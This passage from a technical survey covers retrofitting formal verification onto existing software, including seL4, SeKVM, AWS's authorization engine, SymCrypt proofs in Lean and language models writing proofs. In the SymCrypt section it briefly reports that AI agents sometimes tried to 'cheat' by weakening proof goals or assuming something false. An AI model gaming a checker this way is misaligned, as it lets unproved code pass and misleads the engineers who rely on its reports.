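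Developing all this took 27.5 person-months. It produced descriptions of 370 functions that people can reason about, along with good evidence that the descriptions match the binaries. It did not show that the functions do what they should, so the work of finding specifications still lay ahead. (Language models have since written proofs about binaries, which a later section covers.)

The seL4 researchers avoided much of this loss of structure by doing their proof on the C code and using a separate tool to link it to the binary. That tool worked on C code that already had a proof, so it would not by itself solve the problem for unverified kernels.

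### Comparison with seL4

| | seL4 | Hyper-V | PikeOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | written to be proved | commercial product, unchanged | commercial product, unchanged |
| Size | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 50,000 to 105,000 lines in total | under 10,000 lines |
| Processor cores in the proof | one | several | one |
| Interruptions inside the kernel | at a few chosen points | threads run at the same time | possible in many places |
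| Proof tool | Isabelle, with people directing the proof | VCC, automatic after annotation | VCC, automatic after annotation |
| Functional correctness | all the C code except startup | parts of the C code | some core parts |
| Assembly | assumed correct | safety checks on about 90% | verified for a simple system call |
| Compiler | assumed correct at first, later checked on two kinds of processor | assumed correct | assumed correct |

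The survey, written by people who worked on harder kinds of code, criticises the seL4 proof for ignoring important hardware issues and for what it calls a "rather unrealistic" treatment of interrupts. The seL4 team had deliberately designed the kernel so that a simple treatment of them would be accurate. That was a good decision for a new kernel, but it wasn't an option for anyone verifying Hyper-V or PikeOS.

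Hyper-V was much larger than seL4 and ran on several cores, so it is not a fair test of whether retrofit verification is harder than building for verification. PikeOS is a better comparison because it and seL4 both descend from L4, are about the same size, and were verified for one core. The seL4 team finished its functional correctness proof, while the PikeOS team completed only parts of its own. Baumann and colleagues don't say how many person-years the PikeOS verification took, and the two teams used different tools, so the unchanged code may account for only part of the difference.

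Baumann and colleagues themselves say the "silver bullet" for missing specifications is to develop software with verification in mind from the start. Later projects on commercial hypervisors had smaller targets. Microsoft added a verified parser to Hyper-V, and *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides Linux's hypervisor into a small core and a set of untrusted services, so that its security can be proved by verifying only the core.

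## Restructuring code until it can be proved

The Hyper-V and PikeOS teams had to verify the code as they found it. Engineers who are free to edit the code can often remove a difficulty instead of working around it in the proof. The old system stays in use, but they change some of its code to make the proof easier.

### Four operations

Beckert and colleagues treat a verification project as a set of concerns. A concern is a pair (S, P), where P is a piece of the program and S is the specification it should meet. The engineer starts with one large concern and applies four operations until only small, simple concerns remain.

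Decomposition splits the program into parts and gives each part its own contract. It can also split the specification, for example by proving separately that a function terminates and that its result is correct. KeY allows a contract on a block of statements inside a long method, so the engineer doesn't have to break the method up. Someone still has to show that the parts together satisfy the original requirement.

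Abstraction hides a detail behind a simpler description. For instance, a proof about the sorting algorithm quicksort can treat the choice of pivot (the element that divides the array) as random, because the algorithm sorts correctly whichever element it picks. A separate refinement proof must then show that the real code makes one of the choices the description allows.

Substitution replaces the program or the specification with a version that is easier to verify. The new version becomes the product, so the engineer doesn't have to relate it to the old one. However, any finished proof that relied on the old version needs checking and perhaps redoing.

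Local verification deals with the concerns that the other operations cannot simplify further. The engineer addresses each one with a suitable technique, which may be an interactive proof, an automatic checker or a test. The engineer may instead add some concerns to the list of assumptions.

Abstraction and substitution can both start from the same simplified code, but users have to run that code only after a substitution, when the proof doesn't apply to the old code. After an abstraction, the old code keeps running, and the refinement proof connects it to the simple description.

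### The election result, before and after

In the electronic voting system that Beckert and colleagues worked on, each voter casts one vote remotely, and the server publishes the totals once everyone has voted. The aim was to prove that the public learns nothing confidential about the votes. The server retrieved the result with a method like this one, shortened here:

```
byte[] getResult() {
    if (!resultReady()) return null;
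    int[] copy = new int[candidates];
    for (int i = 0; i < candidates; i++)
        copy[i] = votes[i];
    return format(copy);    // builds a text message, then encodes it as bytes
}
```

For their prototype, the researchers replaced it with this:

```
int[] getResult() {
    return resultReady() ? votes : null;
}
```

| Change | What the proof no longer needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
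| Return the array itself, not a copy | A loop invariant and reasoning about a newly allocated array | That no caller changes the totals through the returned array |
| Return numbers, not text | Reasoning about strings and their encoding | That the published message reports the totals correctly |
| Use a conditional expression, not an `if` | A separate branch of the proof for each case | Nothing |

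Beckert and colleagues call the copying superfluous, which it was in the original, where the formatting code only read the array. In the new version, the caller receives the server's own array, so it could overwrite the totals. Only code in the same class can call the method, which limits the danger, but that code could pass the array on.

Removing the text formatting saved the most work. But the proof about the new method would still succeed if the formatting code printed one candidate's total beside another candidate's number. This omission matters less for confidentiality, because the formatting code uses only totals that the server is about to publish.

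The conditional expression helps because KeY records it as one value that depends on the condition and continues with a single proof. At an `if` statement, KeY splits the proof and follows each branch separately, so ten such statements in a row can produce 1,024 branches. The researchers kept the `null` result to stay close to the original code, although they think an exception would be better design.

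They removed the logging calls from the vote-counting code with a program slicer, a tool that keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen value. Suppose one line adds a vote to a total and the next writes "vote received" to a log. If the slicer finds that the logger cannot affect the totals, it drops the second line. The researchers then verified the smaller program with KeY. The result also holds for the original code as long as the slicer is correct, so the slicer becomes part of the trusted base. A slice supports proofs only about the values it was made to preserve. A log that has no effect on the totals might still record how somebody voted, and a proof about that would have to include the logging code.

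Even these changes were not always enough, so the team wrote a series of prototypes, each slightly more complex than the last, and verified them in turn. The code changed little between prototypes, but the specification grew considerably. The team still found this easier than writing the complete specification in one step.

### Splitting KVM

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. Together with Linux, it has more than two million lines of code, far too many to simplify function by function. Li and colleagues instead split the system in two to make SeKVM, their version for Arm processors. A small core called KCore runs at the processor's highest privilege level for hypervisors. The rest, including most of KVM and the whole host Linux kernel, forms KServ, which runs at a lower level and can use only the memory that KCore makes available to it.

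The division of labour is easiest to see when a virtual machine needs more memory:

1. The virtual machine uses an address with no memory behind it, and the processor switches to KCore.
2. KCore saves the virtual machine's registers in its own private memory and starts KServ.
3. KServ chooses a free page of memory and proposes it to KCore.
4. KCore checks that the page doesn't belong to KCore or another virtual machine, and that no device assigned to KServ or another virtual machine can reach it.
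5. KCore removes the page from KServ's page table, records the new owner and adds the page to the virtual machine's table.
6. KCore restores the registers, and the virtual machine continues.

KServ still does the complicated part, which is choosing the page to use, and KCore only checks the choice. When a virtual machine shuts down, KCore overwrites its pages with zeros before KServ can use them again. KServ also handles disk and network I/O, so virtual machines have to encrypt any data they send through it.

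### What the proof says about SeKVM

Li and colleagues proved that KCore's code refines a specification, and that any system obeying the specification protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data. They express both properties as noninterference, meaning that one party's actions make no difference to another party's private data. Let V(σ, p) be the data that is private to p in machine state σ, where p is a virtual machine or KServ. In simplified form, the theorem is:

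> If V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p), and the system moves from σ₁ to σ₁′ and from σ₂ to σ₂′, then V(σ₁′, p) = V(σ₂′, p).

For confidentiality, p is KServ, and the two states differ only in a number stored by a virtual machine. KServ's data is the same in both runs, so KServ cannot learn the number. For integrity, p is the virtual machine, and KServ's behavior varies. The theorem holds for every possible KServ, including one controlled by an attacker, so nobody has to verify the Linux code inside it.

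Strict noninterference would forbid normal use. If a virtual machine encrypts a secret and passes the result to KServ for sending, different secrets put different encrypted data in KServ's memory. The proof therefore replaces deliberately released data with values that depend only on the reader's own state. This allows the release without proving that the encryption is secure. Li and colleagues assume that virtual machines don't give their own secrets away.

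Multiple processors create a subtler problem. Suppose a function should map page 7 into a virtual machine, but first maps page 8 and then corrects the mapping, holding a lock throughout. An ordinary refinement proof could accept this, since the final result is correct and no other KCore code can intervene. But another processor's hardware reads page tables without taking the lock, so a program running there could briefly read page 8, which might belong to someone else. Li and colleagues therefore compare every value that an outside reader could observe. The correct function exposes only the old and new mappings. The faulty function also exposes the mapping to page 8, so its proof fails.

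| Part of SeKVM | Lines |
|---|---|
| KCore, in C and assembly | 3,800 |
| Verified cryptographic library added to KCore | 10,100 |
| Changes to KVM code in KServ | 1,500 |
| Specifications, in 34 layers | 6,000 |
| Model of the machine | 1,800 |
| Proofs that the code meets the specifications | 20,100 |
| Security proofs | 4,800 |

The split took one person-year and the proof, in Rocq, took two. Only about 500 of KCore's 3,800 lines came from KVM, so the researchers could write most of the verified code to suit the proof. For instance, each layer of KCore may call only lower layers, which rules out recursion, so they rewrote a recursive KVM routine as a loop. SeKVM is good evidence that engineers can add a provable boundary to a huge existing system, but much weaker evidence about proving old code, because the proved part contains so little of it.

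The restructuring also introduced faults. The proof exposed five in earlier versions of the split, any of which could have broken the isolation between virtual machines and KServ. In one, KCore checked the ownership of only the first of the 512 small pages that make up a large page. The security proofs exposed most of the faults after the code had already passed its refinement proof, which it did because the specification accurately described the same insecure behaviour.

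The theorem depends on the usual assumptions about the compiler, the proof assistant and the machine model, and it excludes attacks that infer secrets from timing and other side effects. The researchers did not formally connect their proofs about C with those about assembly. The theorem also does not cover availability, because KServ schedules the virtual machines and an attacker who controls it can refuse to run them.

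Like VCC, the original proof assumed that memory accesses take effect in order, which Arm processors do not guarantee. Suppose one processor saves a virtual machine's registers and then marks the machine as free to run elsewhere. Another processor may see the mark before the saved registers arrive, and resume the virtual machine with old values. Tao, Yao and colleagues proved in *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* that if a kernel meets six conditions on its locks and memory accesses, a proof that assumes in-order memory accesses also holds on Arm. They then showed that SeKVM meets a slightly weaker but still sufficient version of these conditions. This took 3,800 more lines of proof for SeKVM itself, and no changes to its code or existing proofs. Reviewers reproduced the paper's results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

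### Speed and new kernel versions

Basic hypervisor operations took 17% to 28% longer in SeKVM than in unmodified KVM on a server with an AMD processor. Tao and colleagues found that the same operations took about twice as long on an HP server, whose processor has a very small cache for address translations. Real applications spend little of their time on these operations, and SeKVM was never more than 10% slower than KVM in five application benchmarks on both servers. This was also true with 32 virtual machines on the HP server. Li and colleagues measured their largest slowdown when a virtual machine sent bulk data over a network, because its driver has to call KCore to share each packet. Virtual machines need modified drivers to make these calls.

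Benchmark results support the decision to keep KVM's features, even though they made the proof harder. Turning off support for large pages and fast networking and giving each virtual machine only one processor made many benchmarks run more than four times slower than on full SeKVM. A hypervisor without these features would have been easier to verify, but cloud providers would have had little reason to use it.

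SeKVM started from Linux 4.18. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that moving it to Linux 5.4 required changes to fewer than 100 lines of KServ and none to KCore or the proofs. Tao and colleagues later covered eight kernel versions, from 4.18 to 5.5. They also added a second page-table format, which required new proofs only for the page-table code.

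These ports took little effort because the theorem already covers every possible KServ. Linux developers can rewrite a driver or a scheduler without affecting the proof, as long as KCore stays the same. The PikeOS team, whose annotations were spread through the kernel's own code, had to freeze the version it was verifying.

### Proving that two versions agree

Regression verification proves that a changed program behaves like the old one, without requiring a specification of what either should do. In general, this is as hard as proving full correctness. But Beckert and colleagues point out that if the two programs have nearly the same structure, the difficulty depends on the differences between them, not on their size.

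The repair to binary search replaced `(low + high) / 2` with `low + (high − low) / 2`. Given the same array and key, both versions start with the same `low` and `high`. If those values agree at the start of a pass and `low + high` doesn't overflow, both formulas give the same `mid`. Both versions then make the same comparison and the same update, so `low` and `high` still agree at the end of the pass. By induction, the two versions return the same result. This proof doesn't require the array to be sorted, or the invariant about which elements are smaller than the key. It fails only when `low + high` overflows, which is the one case the repair was meant to change.

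The same idea could narrow the gap left by the simplified `getResult`. An engineer would prove that whenever the result is ready, the old method returns what `format` produces from the new method's array. The proof requires an invariant for the copying loop, to show that the two arrays have the same contents, but no reasoning about strings, because `format` appears on both sides and equal inputs give equal outputs. The engineer could then verify the new method and leave the old one running. Beckert and colleagues recommend this approach where nobody may change the existing code.

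Regression verification preserves faults along with everything else. If `format` reports the totals wrongly, the equivalence proof still succeeds.

### A bootloader and its verifier

SeKVM was the work of verification specialists. *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader* (Gordon and Weinhold, 2025) describes a retrofit by systems developers with no previous experience of verification. They used Verus, a verifier for Rust whose contracts look much like ordinary Rust. Most earlier Verus projects had started from scratch with what the paper calls "proof-oriented code", written with the prover in mind. Gordon and Weinhold wanted to know whether Verus would also work on an existing bootloader.

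The bootloader starts a computer in stages. Each stage receives a secret, uses it to derive a secret for the next stage, and must erase its own before handing over control. Otherwise, a later stage could impersonate an earlier one. The proof had to show that each stage clears all of its program data before the next one runs.

The original code had 1,332 lines, and the team added 742 for the proof, a proof-to-code ratio of 0.56. The ratios they list for other Verus projects range from about 2 to more than 13. The bootloader proof covers one narrow property, and Gordon and Weinhold expect the ratio to rise as they add others, so the low ratio doesn't mean that existing code is easier to verify.

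The proof also assumes a lot. Ordinary Rust code clears one range of memory, and a short assembly routine clears the adjacent range. The team used Verus to prove that the two ranges together cover everything, but assumed that each operation clears its range. They also assumed that no code had copied the secrets elsewhere. They trusted libraries with about 88,000 lines of code, although the bootloader uses only a small part of them.

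The team had to change working code to suit the verifier, Verus. They split functions into smaller ones that were easier to specify. Verus did not support constants attached to a type, so they replaced each one with a function that always returns the same value. They also made some general-purpose code specific to one case. They found that working around missing language features made the code longer and harder to read, so these workarounds would be hard to justify for any reason other than the proof.

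Rust's compiler processes the rearranged code but not the proof annotations. One of the three boot programs shrank from 58 to 42 kilobytes, while the others stayed about the same size. In simulation, the last boot stage took 6.6% longer, or about 5 milliseconds, and the other stages took no longer than before.

Better tools can make some of this rewriting unnecessary. *Spoq* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for Rocq proofs that apply to unmodified C code.

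### The program users had come to trust

Users may object that a restructured program is no longer the one they learned to trust, the same concern that Beckert and colleagues raise about complete rewrites. Years of use provide evidence about many things that a proof leaves out because nobody thought to specify them, such as whether an unusual network card works or how the system behaves when a disk is full.

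The projects above partly support the objection. Splitting KVM introduced five security faults in new code, and even the bootloader's modest rearrangement changed the programs that users run. The SeKVM proof caught those five faults because they violated the property being proved. It would not have caught a change that stopped a device from working, which only testing or use would reveal.

The objection is weak when the running program stays the same, as it does after slicing or after an abstraction with a refinement proof. For a small substitution, regression verification can justify extending trust in the old code to the new code. SeKVM is harder to judge. Li and colleagues did not prove that it behaves like the old KVM, and they did not aim for full equivalence, because they split KVM to take powers away from Linux. Their benchmarks show that common server programs still run properly,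 and users keep the Linux drivers they rely on. But KCore had no record of service when they published the proof.

Long service is also poor evidence that software can resist attackers. A hypervisor may run ordinary workloads for ten years without any virtual machine trying to read another's memory through a half-finished page-table update. Users who trusted KVM to withstand such an attack had little experience to support that trust, and the restructured version gives them better grounds for it than the original did.

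## Replacing or isolating parts of an old system

SeKVM's developers isolated one part of a single program from the rest. Engineers can also isolate or replace parts of a whole system. Appel, in *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, points out that someone must still verify the isolation mechanism, and that proving it memory-safe is not enough. A kernel that never overruns a buffer can still mistakenly give one program access to another's memory.

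### Moving a helicopter onto seL4

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it as a test vehicle in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Boeing had designed the helicopter's software for safety, not security, and in 2013 a red team (professional attackers who test defences) broke into it. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that this took less than an hour because third-party components had configuration and memory faults. The red team could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

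The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer reads sensors and controls the aircraft. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, so it is the one that outsiders can reach. Its original software was a single program of 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers moved it onto seL4:

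1. They ran Linux and the whole mission program in one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for communicating with the ground and one for camera-based navigation. A separate component gave both of them access to the network. The parts could exchange data only through channels that the engineers had defined.
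3. They rewrote the ground communication, cryptography and mission management to run directly on seL4, without Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system from what they knew about each part.

The engineers wrote the new parts in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They later rewrote some of the flight computer's software in Ivory too, but kept its unverified commercial operating system, VxWorks, because of the hardware. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable, since outsiders can reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

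After these changes, the helicopter's security depends on much less code. An attacker who takes over the network component can alter packets, but the cryptographic code will reject any unauthorised command. An attacker who takes over the camera's virtual machine can send false data to the mission manager, which checks it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team had six weeks to attack this design, with all the source code and documentation, and administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine. The team could destroy the camera application, but it could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while a compromised USB device and malicious camera software attacked it. The attacks damaged some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

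These tests are good evidence because the attackers started inside the system, where a successful break-in would have put them. They still don't amount to a proof, and the proofs themselves covered only some of the system:

| Part | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 with support for virtual machines | C code meets its specification, on 32-bit Arm | integrity and confidentiality |
| Program that sets up the components at startup | a detailed model of it | its code |
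| Generated code that connects components | remote procedure calls | other kinds of connection |
| New mission software | memory safety, through Ivory's type system | for most of it, that it does the right thing |
| VxWorks on the flight computer | nothing | everything |
| The system as a whole | nothing | that the parts together provide the intended security |

The first row matters most. The red team tested the separation that seL4's integrity theorem describes, but the theorem did not yet cover a kernel that hosts virtual machines.

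The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the "unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained. DARPA had excluded much of communications security from the programme. Some engineers misunderstood what a tool guaranteed and got less protection than they expected. Some specifications were also wrong. One aircraft violated its geofence, a software limit on where it may fly. The red team could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.

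Fisher and colleagues write that Little Bird's geofencing software was proved functionally correct. Draper does not say which aircraft broke its geofence, but a proof of functional correctness could not have exposed a faulty specification. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. That fits Draper's account only if specification errors don't count as vulnerabilities.

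The method also works only for properties that depend on which parts can communicate. It can stop the camera software from communicating with the controls, but it can't show that the navigation software chooses a sensible route.

### Cryptography in Firefox and the Linux kernel

Isolation limits the damage a faulty component can do, but some components have to be correct. Such a component is easiest to replace if it has a narrow interface. Cryptography is close to ideal in this respect. A hash function takes in bytes and returns bytes, and a published standard specifies the output for every input.

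Firefox and the Linux kernel contain code from HACL*, a library that researchers wrote in a language designed for proof. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the researchers proved that its algorithms are memory-safe and match their mathematical specifications. A compiler then turned 245,000 lines of verified source into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Google's BoringSSL library uses code from a similar project, Fiat-Crypto, for arithmetic on very large numbers.

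Comparing the old and new code is simple, since both must produce the same bytes. Standards bodies also publish test inputs with their expected results. Performance is a harder requirement, because verified code has to compete with routines that experts have tuned for years. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmarks in which HACL* was 20% to 40% faster than Microsoft's library at AES-GCM encryption but over 40% slower at SHA-3 hashing.

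### Parsers in Hyper-V's network path

Hyper-V's network code must interpret messages from virtual machines, any of which may belong to an attacker. *Programming with Proofs* (2020) explains why this is difficult to do by hand in C. The messages have variable lengths and several layers of headers, and the arithmetic on lengths can overflow. Some messages also sit in memory that the virtual machine can still change, which makes possible a bug called a double fetch. Suppose the host reads a length of 64 and checks that 64 bytes fit in its buffer. If the virtual machine then changes the length to 6,000 and the host reads it again before copying, the host overruns its buffer.

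In *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) present EverParse3D, which generates a C parser from a description of a message format. Automatic proofs show that the parser is memory-safe, that its arithmetic doesn't overflow, that it follows the description, and that it has no double fetches. Microsoft's engineers described nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols, and Swamy and colleagues report that the generated parsers replaced the handwritten ones. About 6,000 lines of description produced 30,000 lines of C.

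The parsers had to be fast because they check every packet that passes through Hyper-V. The slowdown from run-time checks was one reason adding even basic bounds checks to the old C code was hard.

The proofs compare each parser with its description, not with the parser it replaces. If existing virtual machines send a slightly irregular message that the old code accepted, a verified parser whose description is too strict will reject it. Only tests against real traffic can find such cases. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) notes that verified parsers in commercial use have mostly handled flat network formats, in which each field has a tag, a length and a value.

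### Amazon's authorization engine

Amazon Web Services' authorization engine was harder to replace because no outside standard defined the right answers. The engine decides whether a customer's access rules permit a request. More than 200 services use it, and it runs over a billion times a second.

In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they first considered verifying the existing Java code with OpenJML or KeY. Those tools handled the code's exceptions and changing data structures poorly, so the team wrote a new engine in Dafny and compiled it to Java. The work took four years.

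They reconstructed the specification from the old code and its documentation, and proved 52 properties of it, including that a rule denying a request overrides any rule allowing it. They then proved that the new engine always gives the answer the specification prescribes.

For example, a rule may contain a wildcard pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any text. At each star, the specification tries both ending the star's match and extending it by one character. This is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The production version takes at most quadratic time, and Dafny checks that both versions agree on every pattern and every text. Of the production version's 220 lines, 111 exist only for the proof.

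None of this shows that the specification matches the old engine, so the team made the specification executable and ran it beside the old code. Purely random requests were of little use because they rarely match any rule, and both versions deny requests that match none. The team wrote generators for rules and requests that do match, and found 13 differences.

Throughout 2023, they also ran successive versions of the new engine in production alongside the old one, starting with 0.1% of samples and working up to all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all due to the specification. For example, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates, reasoning that a change to a rule can take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. Suppose a rule allows access until 0.5 seconds after noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds after noon. The old engine denies it. Without milliseconds, both times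 become noon, so the new engine would allow it. The team fixed the specification to match the old behaviour.

The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 production samples, or about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon switched to it in 2024, kept the old engine running in the background for another month, and found no differences.

Amazon required the new engine to be at least as fast as the old one, on average and for the slowest requests. Average response time fell by 65%. The standard Dafny compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so the team wrote another compiler for a subset of Dafny. The engineers who ran the old engine could then review the new Java without learning Dafny. However, nobody has proved the new compiler correct. Random tests exposed several bugs in it, which the team fixed.

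### Microsoft's cryptography, from C to Rust to Lean

Special compilers generate the production code for HACL* and Amazon's engine. Ho and colleagues found that product engineers are wary of generated code and worry that they won't be able to maintain it. Their project at Microsoft therefore verifies Rust code as the programmers wrote it. The code is part of SymCrypt, Windows's main cryptographic library, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust.

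A tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the program, and another, Aeneas, translates that into Lean functions. Consider this small function, adapted from an example by Ho and colleagues, which computes the remainder of x after division by 3,329:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;    // 0 or 1
    *x = *x - q * 3329;
}
```

The function avoids a slow division by multiplying by roughly 2^32/3,329 and dropping the last 32 bits. For x = 5,000, the quotient q is 1 and the result is 1,671. The Rust function changes x in place, while the Lean function takes x and returns the new value, which is much easier to reason about. This translation works because Rust's rules guarantee that no other part of the program can use x while the function is changing it. A proof about C code would first have to establish this.

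The theorem is that if x is less than 2 × 3,329, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. To prove this, Lean has to show that the multiplications don't overflow, that the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and that the result is correct, which it does automatically for this function.

For harder functions, AI agents wrote the proofs. People reviewed the specifications, which follow the published standards almost line by line, and the main theorem statements. They had to do this because the agents sometimes tried to "cheat" by weakening a goal or assuming something false. The agents produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for 16,700 lines of Rust. Ho and colleagues put the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied a lot.

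The proofs exposed faults in the Rust code. One was in the new Rust version of SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which can return its output in several pieces. If a request began partway through an eight-byte block, the code overwrote bytes it had just produced. The SymCrypt team found the same fault independently by comparing outputs.

Another fault was in code for FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging keys. A function compares two arrays and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It collects all the differing bits in a 16-bit number d, subtracts 1 and shifts the result right by 8 places. If the arrays are equal, d is 0, the subtraction wraps around, and the function returns 255. But if the arrays differ somewhere in each of the 16 bit positions, d is 65,535, and the function also returns 255. Shifting by 16 places instead of 8 fixes the fault.

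Rust also had to match the speed of the old C code, and mostly it does:

| Algorithm | Status of the Rust code | Speed relative to SymCrypt's C |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | in SymCrypt | 8% faster |
| ML-KEM, sending and receiving keys | in SymCrypt | 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast |
| ML-DSA, checking signatures | experimental | 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast |
| AES-GCM | partly experimental | 11% slower |
| SHA-2 | experimental | 20% to 40% slower |

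The theorems still depend on several unverified tools, including the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas, and on hand-written descriptions of some processor instructions. They don't rule out timing leaks, which SymCrypt's developers test for separately.

### A Linux parser and a missing compiler flag

SymCrypt's programmers had their own reasons for moving to Rust. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a project at the company Runtime Verification that combines the rewrite and the proof. The project started with the Linux code that parses a USB camera's description of its video formats. This parser had two serious memory faults, found in 2008 and 2024, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones.

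The parser reads the camera's data twice. The first pass counts the entries so that the driver can reserve enough memory, and the second writes them to that memory. The 2024 fault occurred because the second pass could write more entries than the first had counted. Klaus's team copied the C code out of the kernel without changing its logic, rewrote it in Rust, and gave both versions the same generated inputs.

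The two versions gave different sizes for a video frame, which the driver computes as bits per pixel × width × height / 8. The product can be too large for a signed 32-bit integer. The kernel's developers compile with the option `-fno-strict-overflow`, which, like `-fwrapv`, makes such a number wrap around. The test setup lacked this option, so the compiler optimised the C code differently. With the option restored, the two versions matched on all 54,019 test runs.

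Klaus then noticed that the size they agreed on was wrong. For a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, the product is 2^32, which wraps around to 0. The driver would record a size of 0 for a frame that needs 512 megabytes. Klaus found that attackers cannot use this to corrupt memory, but a faulty camera could trigger an error in the driver. Someone else had reported the problem ten days earlier, and Klaus has since submitted further patches for it.

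The team translated the Rust version into Lean with Charon and Aeneas. They proved that it never has undefined behaviour, and that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second writes. They have not finished proving that the parser handles every valid description without stopping. An AI prover helped by showing that an early version of the counting theorem was false because a running total could overflow. The new parser is still a prototype outside the kernel.

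### Where verified parts still fail

Most of the known failures occur at the boundary between verified and unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines libcrux, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Signal, and a related library. Of the 13 vulnerabilities it lists, nine were in unverified code around the proofs. In one, two versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders, and some Signal messages failed to decrypt. The paper doesn't compare libcrux with an unverified library, so the count isn't evidence against verification. But users can conclude little from a library being called "verified" unless they know which functions the proofs cover.

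Verifying more of a system doesn't always reduce the unverified code it depends on. HACL* needs 1,800 lines of supporting C that its proofs don't cover. Ho and colleagues report that adopters of a related library often kept their own unverified code for detecting processor features and choosing between implementations. That is a natural decision for a product team, but a mistake in that code can run the wrong routine, even if the routine itself has been proved correct.

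The tools that connect source code to proofs are another boundary. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, reports faults in projects from libcrux's developers, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, also argues that the developers' translator, hax, sometimes changes the meaning of Rust code when translating it for the prover. That criticism does not cover Aeneas, but anyone relying on the SymCrypt proofs has to trust Aeneas to preserve the code's meaning too.

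Developers replacing old code also have to decide which of its oddities to keep. Amazon's team treated the old engine as the standard, which was sensible because customers had built their access rules around it. Klaus's team treated the old C code the same way and reproduced a fault that nobody wanted. Comparing outputs doesn't show whether users depend on an oddity, and the old code seldom records this.

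Finally, a verified part often shares memory and privileges with the code around it. If a stray write elsewhere in a browser replaces a key, a verified encryption function will use the wrong key. Hyper-V's parser may check a message correctly, but the virtual machine may change the message before older code rereads it from shared memory. Isolation has a similar weakness because it relies on hardware to restrict devices, as LionsOS does for its Linux drivers.

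Replacement and isolation work best together. On Little Bird, the new cryptographic code ran in its own seL4 component, so the camera software couldn't access its keys. A verified library inside a browser or the Linux kernel isn't protected in this way from the code it shares memory with.

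## Having language models write proofs for existing code

The AI agents that verified Microsoft's Rust code and moved CompCert to Lean worked on programs that already suited proof. In 2026, researchers also tried language models on ordinary code that nobody had prepared for proof, including compiled binaries in several projects. In the largest project, Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

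### Guessing and checking

A language model writes a proof for a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, which checks it. If the proof assistant returns an error, the model revises the proof and tries again. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker is a small program that rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks.

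Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once a theorem is stated correctly, the text of its proof hardly matters. Nobody has to read the proof, so it can be long, repetitive and ugly. But Langley also notes that some proofs are so complicated that the checker runs out of memory, and that teams have to organise their proofs so that a change in the code doesn't force them to redo too much. The second problem matters less if a model can redo the work easily.

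Automatic provers existed long before language models, but people still had to do the hardest part. The engineers who used VCC on Hyper-V had to supply every contract and invariant, and when the prover got stuck they had to work out why. Langley describes users of a similar tool developing a "sixth sense" for what its solver could handle. A language model can propose an invariant, read the error message and try another, spending some computing time on a wrong guess that might take an engineer days. This matters a great deal for existing code, which usually has no recorded invariants.

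Models needed more help at first. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as "project manager" for the whole formalisation.

A failed proof can also point to a fault in the program. Suppose a library contains this function, which reads a name from a block of `size` bytes. The first byte gives the length of the name, and `name` has room for 64 bytes:

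```
int read_name(const unsigned char *data, size_t size, char *name) {
    if (size == 0) return -1;
    size_t n = data[0];
    if (n > size - 1) return -1;    // the block is too short
    memcpy(name, data + 1, n);
    name[n] = 0;                    // marks the end of the name
    return 0;
}
```

The function writes n + 1 bytes to `name`, so the proof has to show that n is at most 63. The code establishes only that n is at most 255, because n comes from a single byte, and that n is at most `size − 1`. Neither bound is enough, so the proof cannot proceed.

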